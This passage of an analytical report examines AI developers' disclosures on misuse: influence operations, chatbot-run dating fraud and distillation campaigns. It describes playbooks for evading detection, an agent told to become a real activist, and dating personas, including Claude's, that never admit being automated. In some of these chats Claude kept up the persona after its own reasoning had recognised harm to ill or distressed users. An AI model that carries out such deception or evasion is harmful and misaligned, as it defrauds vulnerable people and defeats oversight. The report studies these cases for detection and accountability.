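The articles alone would have been weak evidence, because local newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish near-identical stories within minutes of each other. But about 70 of these sites ran on shared hosting and were served by a single software installation. Their owner had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and the journalists named in the bylines did not exist. Each site had a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, most created in June and July 2025, promoted the articles with comments.

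Anthropic connected the network to one Claude account and traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which suggests it worked for whoever paid. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were. It found little sign that real readers responded, and rated the operation Category Two.

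This network was large, but it had only one Claude account. Five of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report involved a single account. In these cases, investigators mostly linked websites and social media profiles to each other and then to the account.

In GTG-54006, by contrast, a single operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power after an uprising in 2024. The operator targeted rural supporters with limited literacy. A program named "fake_news_3.py" sent Claude requests for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts.

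Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. If the operator spread these evenly, each account handled only three or four batches, so no account would necessarily have stood out by volume. But the program and the fixed format of its output were distinctive, and Anthropic has since built detectors based on the operation's patterns in case the operator returns.

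In this case, linking the accounts revealed the scale of the operation, but a reviewer could have recognised the misuse without it, because the operator described the output as "fake news" and wrote that nobody knew it was fake.

### Shared playbooks and outside tips

The users in GTG-84006 shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but Anthropic connected them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. They all worked through an AI agent platform called Viktor, and investigators found the same playbook in every workspace's memory files, with lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection.

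This similarity could be innocent in other settings, since people who use the same platform may inherit its files, as the councils do with their supplier's template. Other evidence was more specific to the MEK. At least four of the people behind the campaign worked for official media outlets of the movement's political front. One user had loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse. Users mentioned the movement's leadership and a committee that approved content, and they often wrote "per our contract". Anthropic calls central direction likely but says it could not verify the extent of that control.

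Influence operations increasingly keep their instructions in stored documents. Anthropic describes operations that reuse these instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The people who produce the content don't need to coordinate or even know each other, so an investigator can't assume that users with no contact are acting independently.

In Kenya, one person used a Claude account to generate batches of exactly 50 tweets, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs, while others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-54004, found the account after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

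The same person used the template word for word to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post, so the template was a sign of how this marketer worked rather than of a political cause. Anthropic considers it plausible that the campaign was aligned with the governing coalition, but found no evidence that the government was involved.

Tips also came from outside the AI industry. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell" after a lead from Meta. In this operation, a ChatGPT account that probably originated in Russia produced articles for African news sites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database, and the photograph used with his name also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

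Anthropic found a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who ran propaganda through a local radio station, after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russia's Wagner Group. The project's researchers independently confirmed who was involved, which is stronger outside confirmation than Anthropic offers for most of its cases.

### Comparing the cases

Eight of the operations compare as follows. "Accounts" here means accounts with the AI developer, not social media profiles.

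| Case | Accounts | First lead | Linking evidence | Outside confirmation | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Special Operations | 1 | Not published | Status reports, a rare hashtag, the name of a known website | Earlier press reports of matching harassment | Not rated |
| Dark Clark | A cluster | Probably the internal reports | Internal reports, fake persona | Peruvian and Polish press on the school event | 5 |
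| Fish Food | A set, number not published | Not published | One batch of tweets spread over six X accounts, plans written for Rybar | Earlier research on a related news outlet | Top of 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Several, in at least three countries | Not published | Instructions passed between users, shared Facebook pages | Facebook's data on page managers | Low 4 |
| GTG-54002 | 1 | Near-identical articles within three minutes | Shared hosting, registration dates, invented journalists | None named | 2 |
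| GTG-54006 | 29 | Internal investigation | Same program and batch format | Matching videos on public channels | 3 |
| GTG-84006 | Several, number not published | Internal investigation | Same playbook and agent platform, users' jobs | None named | 2 |
| GTG-54004 | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | Same template and hashtags | None beyond the tip | 1 |

In most of these cases, a reviewer who opened the right session would have recognised misuse. The Chinese user's request for a smear campaign was explicit enough that the model refused it. The Kenyan marketer asked outright for fake spontaneity. In GTG-84006, one user had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

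GTG-54002 is less clear, because a legitimate publisher might also ask a model to rewrite a news story in a set format, and some publishers want a political slant. The deception is obvious only if someone compares articles with opposite slants or looks up the journalists. Some "Fish Food" sessions could also pass as ordinary work, such as a request for seven short comments on a news story, which any press officer might make. Others were suspicious on their own, such as a request to edit a proposal for an election interference team, which few people would have an innocent reason to make.

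OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocuous or abusive depending on their context. When misuse consisted of such requests, often no single conversation revealed it. In most of the operations in the table, at least one conversation did reveal the misuse, although one session seldom revealed the full size of the operation or who was paying for it.

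Context can clarify whether an ambiguous request is harmful because it may reveal a hidden sponsor or a false identity. A council that wants residents' comments summarised has no hidden sponsor and is not using a false identity.

### How reliable the reports are

Anthropic says it chose its cases for novelty, and OpenAI's reports also cover only selected cases. Careless operators are probably overrepresented, because a person who writes "fake news" in a prompt is easier to catch than one who asks for neutral-sounding copy. Operators who run open models on their own computers don't appear in a developer's records unless, like the Chinese official, they also use a commercial model for their paperwork. These cases therefore don't establish that most influence operators reveal what they are doing in their conversations with a model.

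Neither company reports how many of its investigations ended with an innocent explanation, how many bans it reversed, or how many similar networks it missed. Without these error rates, readers can't tell whether a clue such as a shared template usually leads to a culprit or to unconnected people who use the same software. Anyone applying these methods to lawful users would need to know this, because nearly all of those users are innocent.

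The companies are often more confident that several accounts or websites belong together than about who is behind them. OpenAI writes that at least some of the "Fish Food" accounts likely originated in Russia. It did not attribute "Dark Clark" to a specific group, though it saw signs of a connection with an organisation called Politology. In GTG-54002, Anthropic names the company that ran the network but not the clients who paid for it.

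A bigger problem is that outsiders can't read the prompts. They can check only the public evidence, which includes the domain names, social media handles and other identifiers that Anthropic publishes. A researcher could use these to test whether the fake news sites share a host, but not whether a Claude account wrote the articles. When one company acts on another's tip, their findings are also less independent than they look. If OpenAI had misjudged the Kenyan marketer, Anthropic would have started from the same mistake, although it examined the activity on its own platform before acting.

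Journalists can sometimes confirm part of a company's account. Besides "Dark Clark", OpenAI's October report covered an Iranian campaign that used seven fake journalists to place almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized publications. According to NPR, NBC News found that one outlet, the Middle East Monitor, had published at least 21 articles under four of these journalists' names. The outlet has since removed their author pages. NBC's finding confirms that those articles appeared, but it doesn't independently establish who wrote them.

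The Breakout ratings also leave room for judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because videos matching its output appeared on several channels, but found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond those accounts. It put the French network in Category Two for much the same reason, as its articles appeared on many websites and X accounts but did not catch on. The ratings may differ depending on whether the operator owned the channels, which Anthropic could not fully establish in the Bangladeshi case.

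The companies publish these reports mainly to help others recognise and disrupt similar operations, which doesn't require a representative sample. They also admit that many operations failed. Anthropic says most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine engagement, and a company that only wanted to exaggerate the threat would have no reason to stress this.

### The campaign about data centres

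OpenAI's motives drew more suspicion in June 2026, when it described Chinese operations that had joined an American debate about its own industry. Its report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China.

In the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", users posed as Americans and generated comments and images that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Some of the material drew on a legitimate regional newspaper's coverage of capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Accounts on X that appeared to be fake posted the material next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They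 had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, including one on how to keep Facebook from noticing that their accounts were coordinated.

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI then connected it with another set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on their behaviour. The accounts making the false claim repeatedly amplified posts from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both sets once quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently of OpenAI's assessment.

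OpenAI was more cautious when shared content was its only evidence. One "Tech and Tariffs" account had posted images of the Philippine president that also appeared in a Chinese operation from 2025. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres and some of the accounts it exposed were trying to damage its reputation. It calls the debate legitimate and says that the operators exploited existing public concerns. But its description of AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth sounds more like lobbying than investigation.

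Linvill doubted that the campaign mattered. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* quotes him as saying that Chinese work with AI "has been interesting but not effective". He also questioned whether China would use OpenAI's own product if it seriously wanted to influence this debate. The article also notes that Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said in May that hostility to data centres was not "organic" and could in some cases be linked to foreign money. A report about Chinese trolls gives people who hold this view an easy way to dismiss residents worried about their electricity bills.

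Some of these criticisms have good answers. People who pose as Americans deceive their readers even when what they say about electricity prices is true. OpenAI also disclosed the campaign's failure, reporting no evidence of meaningful breakout for the data-centre posts and giving "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest rating on the scale. Burgum made his claim before the report appeared, so the report can't have caused it. If OpenAI had kept quiet about operations that touched on its business, it would have faced a different and probably worse accusation.

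The report is decent evidence that some people in China pretended to be Americans who opposed data centres. It gives no evidence of how many real Americans oppose them, or why. OpenAI could make it easier to keep these questions separate by letting an outside group examine the underlying records, especially when OpenAI has a stake in the case.

A real householder could have asked ChatGPT for a short, angry comment about her electricity bill and posted it with a link to the same newspaper story. Her comment might have looked almost identical to the operators'. OpenAI based its case against the operators on the combination of prompts in Chinese, disguised locations, invented American identities and work reports about evading detection. In the other operations too, investigators could show that similar text was coordinated only when they could link it to other evidence, such as a shared server,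 a common prompt or instructions from a manager.

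## Dating and romance fraud run through chatbots

Most of the influence operators gave themselves away in what they typed. A network of dating apps that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 is a better example of misuse that a reader could have missed, because its conversations looked like ordinary flirting with a fictional character.

A studio in China ran more than 20 of these apps for American users and advertised them as fully human, but Claude was behind about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, according to Anthropic, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages. That is an average of up to 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day, though many chats were probably short and some very long.

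### How the apps made money

Users swiped through a feed of profiles and had no way to tell real people from the personas. Each match and message used up part of an allowance, and users bought in-app coins to refill it. The studio profited whenever a conversation continued, so its personas didn't need the sick relative or promising investment that romance scammers usually invent.

In its prompt, the studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and supplied pre-recorded video when no real person was available. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

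The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio had recruited as gig workers. They took live video calls and followed users back on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. They also sent messages by tapping one of three replies suggested by a small model from another company. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. Anthropic doesn't say how much the workers knew about the rest of the business.

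The video call that people worried about romance fraud often insist on would have misled them here. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) points out in *AI交友App詐騙* that a live call shows only that a real person took part in it. It doesn't show who writes the other messages, or whether the person on the call is paid to be there.

The studio also used a third company's model to create profile pictures. Each AI company could see only part of the operation, so the one that supplied the reply suggestions might have mistaken it for an ordinary messaging app. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies. In 2025, it had seen a similar but smaller scheme, in which a Telegram bot wrote dating messages for other scammers.

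### What the conversations revealed

Anthropic writes that the studio's prompt read like an ordinary role-play or companion product, and that the deception and the charging were "not visible from inside any exchange". Such products are common and legal. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating by January 2027 for AI companion services that offer romantic or sexual interactions. The character in an honest companion app may flirt, ask about the user's day and stay in role, and a transcript from one of the studio's apps could look the same.

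Still, Anthropic's statement seems slightly too strong. The prompt included instructions never to admit to being automated and to avoid video calls. These were ambiguous warning signs, because a user who knows that a character is artificial may not want it to keep saying so. A false answer to someone who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person would be much clearer evidence. Since the studio tracked suspicious users, some probably asked.

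To establish fraud, investigators needed facts from outside the chats. The advertising promised human matches, so a persona that hid that it was an AI was deceiving customers rather than playing a role they had chosen. The coins meant that customers were paying for this deception. Developer documents showed that the studio had also set out to mislead the app stores. The studio reached Claude through many throwaway organisations, mostly tied to resellers of access, and through its employees' accounts, which an honest companion business would have had little reason to do.

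Some of the outside evidence may have come from other Claude sessions, because the studio also used Claude to build the apps. A request for code to fake profile visitors reveals far more than a persona's question about somebody's weekend. Anthropic doesn't say which components Claude wrote or whether the programming sessions exposed the scheme, so its claim about what was visible applies to the personas' chats, but not necessarily to the studio's other work with Claude.

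Anthropic also does not say what first drew its attention to the network. It mentions that general checks for account abuse often catch accounts of this kind, so these accounts may have looked suspicious before anyone read a conversation, though that is only a guess.

In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude continued the conversation in persona. Some of the users in these exchanges had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happened. A monitor reading Claude's reasoning might have raised an alarm, but the alarm would not have been specific to fraud, since a lonely and seriously ill person could cause the same concern in an honest companion app.

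### Why content filters miss friendly conversation

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard moderation tools could recognise romance-baiting, a related fraud in which a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 250 conversations, each covering seven days of the friendly stages before any demand for money. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism.

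The researchers then ran every message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. None correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, but always for the wrong reason. It once classified affectionate teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did far better on fake tax demands, flagging 97.6% of those conversations, because tax scammers threaten people and press them to pay at once.

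Two of the three tools look mainly for toxic language, so they were unlikely to catch a fraudster's friendly messages. All three judged messages one at a time. Gressel and colleagues recommend following a whole conversation and looking for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to money. This could catch some scammers, but their interviews with 145 people from inside scam operations suggest that low-level workers build the relationship, then hand the victim over to senior staff who extract the money. If a model handles only the first stage, its conversations may never turn to money. In GTG-15001, the app collected the payments, so the personas didn't need to mention money.

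The same researchers tested whether models instructed to keep a human persona would admit to being AI. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five versions of the question 20 times each, and none of the models ever admitted it. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the dating studio's prompt also kept Claude in persona in effectively all of the 2026 exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

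People can find such a persona convincing for days. In another of the team's experiments, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was an AI agent. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them, compared with 18% for the human partners. One volunteer asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, but believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

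The comparison with human partners needs some caution. The study had few volunteers, and they had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The study is better evidence that an agent can keep up the pretence for a week than that it would outperform a professional scammer.

### The scammers who kept daily reports

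OpenAI had much clearer evidence in "Date Bait", another romance fraud. It banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, all very likely in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media adverts for a fake dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram.

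On Telegram, workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the flirtation. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete "missions", which were increasingly large payments for things like a VIP card or a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". Once a victim had sent as much as he could, they blocked him.

Taken alone, the receptionist's messages might have passed for companion role-play. But the scammers also used ChatGPT to run their office, and one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The scammers asked for daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and an estimated "kill" value. They also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team".

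Anyone who opened one of the daily reports would have recognised the fraud. Linking the office accounts to the API customer was still useful because it showed how the parts of the scheme fitted together. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made this connection, but the scammers had asked ChatGPT for help integrating the OpenAI API, which would have been an obvious clue.

Date Bait was not unusual in this respect. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Scam compounds have personnel departments, training and performance targets, and people who use a chatbot to write to victims are likely to use it for the rest of their paperwork too. The dating studio had automated most of its correspondence, so most of its traffic contained no office talk.

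OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a later Cambodian network that was equally open about its administration. Its users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. The person typing an incriminating prompt may therefore be a trafficking victim working under threat. A ban stops the account either way, but evidence linking an account to a scam doesn't establish who is responsible for the scam.

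OpenAI began that investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to Date Bait. Even when scammers describe their work openly, someone has to find their conversations among the millions the service handles each day, and a tip from another company is one way to do that.

### How large the frauds were

The two companies measured scale differently. Anthropic counted personas, users and messages over two weeks, so its figures don't show how many people the apps reached in total. The figures don't depend on the studio's own claims, but outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it told one user from another.

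林 notes that the figure of 25,000 counts people who chatted, not people who paid. Anthropic doesn't report how many bought coins or how much they spent. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day after publication, adds that Anthropic did not name the studio and that no third party had yet verified the findings. CNA later covered the case in *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), whose headline quotes someone who found the personas convincing. Such testimony can support the claim of deception but can't confirm the totals.

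OpenAI's account of Date Bait relies mainly on what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. The account also says the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", a stronger claim because many targets presumably stop replying before they pay. The daily reports may also be inaccurate, because a "kill" value was only an estimate of what a victim might pay, and workers who face punishment for missing their quotas have a reason to exaggerate.

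Even a single demand can be hard to interpret. One victim received a letter asking for 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates the sum was closer to $1,200.

OpenAI had better outside evidence of "False Witness", another fraud that very likely came from Cambodia, in which scammers posed as law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already been scammed. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had publicly warned about it. These warnings confirm that the scheme existed but not how much it earned, and OpenAI could not verify the losses in this case either.

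Americans reported losing nearly $1 billion to romance scams in 2025, up 38% from the year before, according to FBI figures in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. Neither developer's evidence shows what share of such losses involves a chatbot.

For the study of delegation, the dating apps show that a harmless-looking conversation can be part of a harm that is visible only in the operator's wider arrangement. Here that arrangement was deceptive, and investigators could find the deception by comparing what the studio promised its customers with what it instructed Claude to do. The same comparison would find no deception in an honest companion app or in the councils' consultation software.

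## Distillation campaigns across thousands of accounts

Each of the dating studio's chats deceived somebody, but a campaign to copy a model can consist of millions of requests that would each be acceptable from another customer. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which includes a prompt resembling those it had received from companies copying Claude. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. Any business analyst might type this, and Anthropic acknowledges that it "may seem benign on its own". The pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

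The senders were practising distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Of the misuse cases that developers have published, these campaigns come closest to harm by accumulation. A single answer is worth almost nothing to the copier and does the developer almost no harm, but a great many answers across a wide range of tasks are valuable to the copier.

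### Why the number of answers matters

In the simplest form of distillation, the copier collects N pairs of a question x and the teacher's answer y. It then adjusts the student's parameters θ to make the teacher's answers more probable, by minimising the average loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

With a million pairs, each contributes about a millionth of the average, so leaving out any one of them would hardly change the student model. The range of topics also matters, because a student model trained on 100,000 answers about spreadsheets will not have learned much about debugging.

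Someone copying a model can also use it to grade the new model's work. In reinforcement learning, the new model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, a request a schoolteacher marking essays might also make.

But the harm doesn't grow in proportion to the volume. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that needed only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated the answers, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. One busy account could collect that many answers. Anthropic also says distillation gave large gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the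 campaigns collected. A limit on volume would therefore miss a small, well-chosen collection.

Single conversations could sometimes reveal the misuse. The coding and data questions looked ordinary by themselves, but many requests also tried to make Claude write out reasoning that Anthropic keeps hidden, and the company has classifiers that look for this. In the largest campaign, Alibaba's requests carried the same added text for this purpose, so an analyst who knew the text could have recognised it from one request. The misuse was more obvious when SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write the software for its distillation project.

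### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

Anthropic's February disclosure named three Chinese laboratories that had together generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

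In June, Anthropic wrote to the US Senate's banking committee about Alibaba, whose AI laboratory makes the Qwen models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the figures in the letter were around 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories. It counted over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and over 23 million for Moonshot between May and July. It counted over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million for Zhipu and over 400,000 for Xiaomi within a few weeks. Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or for MiniMax's later activity.

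These figures don't reliably show how fast the practice grew, because they cover periods of different lengths and Anthropic was improving its detection. The June figure for Alibaba averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the September figure about 1.6 million, although the two periods overlap. Alibaba may have sent more as the summer went on, or Anthropic may have only later recognised some of the traffic as Alibaba's. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

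Where Anthropic gives both exchanges and accounts, a rough average shows how ordinary a single account could look.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
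| Zhipu, cleaning of collected answers | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |

Many office workers send a chatbot more than six requests a day. Nobody types 850 a day, but a coding agent can send hundreds during one task, so even that rate wouldn't prove that any one account was being misused. Both figures are also averages, and some accounts probably sat idle while others were used heavily.

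### What tied the accounts together

Anthropic gives only a general description of the signals it used to link accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. For all three campaigns in the February disclosure, investigators also compared IP addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

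Anthropic relied heavily on metadata to link groups of accounts to named companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

Repeated prompts are the weakest of these signals, as the councils' shared template shows. Payment data is usually stronger evidence, but it could be misleading here because the laboratories mostly bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a bank card shared by a thousand such accounts identifies the reseller but not who sent the prompts.

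Anthropic found in September that some accounts used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. This makes sense for enforcement, but each laboratory's total then depends on how well Anthropic separated that laboratory's requests from everyone else's. Anthropic publishes no error rate for these attributions.

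### Kimi customers who were using Claude

In the September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its Kimi customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. These customers had never signed up for Claude. The almost 300,000 requests in the table come from one ten-day period of this forwarding, and most of the accounts used to send them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

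DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who reached its models through outside coding tools. Anthropic says these customers probably didn't know. Anthropic is less consistent about Moonshot, writing that the company forwarded requests "silently" but also that it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

Much of this was ordinary delegation. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise used Kimi to build an internal system, exposing private code and working passwords from several Chinese companies. An employee of a technology company asked DeepSeek to analyse internal documents. Other relayed requests were more sinister. For example, a user probably linked to the Chinese military asked for an analysis of camera footage of one person's movements. All of these people use general-purpose chatbots, and fraudulent accounts sent their requests to Claude mixed together.

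*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) distinguishes relaying from distillation. A distilled model produces its own answers after training, whereas a relayed request goes to another company's model when the customer asks. Customers can't tell from the answer alone which model produced it. 林 advises companies to ask their suppliers who processes a request, when the supplier switches models and where the data goes.

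Anthropic's investigators learned about this work from conversations sent by people who had no agreement with Anthropic. They could hardly have found the relay without examining its traffic. Still, the engineer's code had reached two companies, only one of which the engineer had chosen.

### What an account count measures

Relaying makes it hard to match accounts to people. Anthropic counted 5,380 accounts but doesn't report how many Kimi customers were behind them. A tally by country would attribute work to Singapore and Japan that people did elsewhere. Removing all the fraudulent accounts from a study of how people use Claude would also remove the lawful work done through them.

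Resale has the same effect on a smaller scale, as in the case Clio found. Stolen access keys make the problem worse, because a legitimate company's account then contains a stranger's requests alongside its own.

Xiaomi's campaign created a different error because the company saved conversations between its customers and its own models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. A person who had delegated a task once, to a Xiaomi model, could therefore also appear in Claude's records, possibly several times. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to those customers.

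SenseTime left even less evidence to count. It bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' chats. Those users were asking for their own purposes, and the copying began after their conversations ended, so nothing in their requests could have indicated that the answers would later train a competitor's model.

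Suppose 50 of the invented councils use a consultation tool built on Kimi, and Moonshot relays their requests to Claude through ten accounts that appear to be in Singapore. Anthropic's records would show ten customers in Singapore, and a survey of the councils would find 50 that use Kimi and none that use Claude. Both figures would be correct given what each source can observe, but an official who believed that different councils relied on different models, and so had different blind spots, would be wrong. Anthropic gives no total for Claude's traffic, so the size of such errors is unknown. They are probably small for Claude as a whole but could be large for one country or one kind of customer.

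### The dispute over distillation

Distillation by itself is a standard technique. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a small one. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers and that the Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its Olmo 3 model. 林 reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation too.

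The accusers therefore have to say what makes some distillation wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines the adversarial kind as systematic and unauthorised use of another model's outputs or reasoning. CNAS's definition also requires the copying to serve a foreign adversary or entities connected with one, so the offence depends partly on the copier's nationality. AsiaOne states that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. Anthropic bases much of its case on fraudulent accounts, which are easier to condemn.

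China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and says some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. This is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't address the charge of fraud. Distilling an openly published model also differs from distilling a service whose terms forbid it. Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, according to an unnamed American source cited by AsiaOne.

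Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. Neither Tian nor Anthropic is a neutral observer. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later. Anthropic also competes with these companies, supports the export controls that limit their supply of chips, and argues that distillation is a reason to keep those controls.

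李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied in July that the new Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and attributed its performance to original architecture. This could be true even if the company also trained on some of Claude's answers. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the relay, and DeepSeek did not respond to an enquiry outside office hours.

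American officials said that Moonshot's K3 came from Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that a Moonshot employee joked in reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Two weeks might be enough to add some fine-tuning data, but not to build a model of that size. Shen also reports that several AI experts criticised the officials for lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

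In September, three US security agencies repeated the accusation about Fable in a joint advisory, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, gives the accusation little support. It describes campaigns aimed at the company's Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it recounts is Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up. The employee's joke is therefore a good answer to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't address the claim about Opus.

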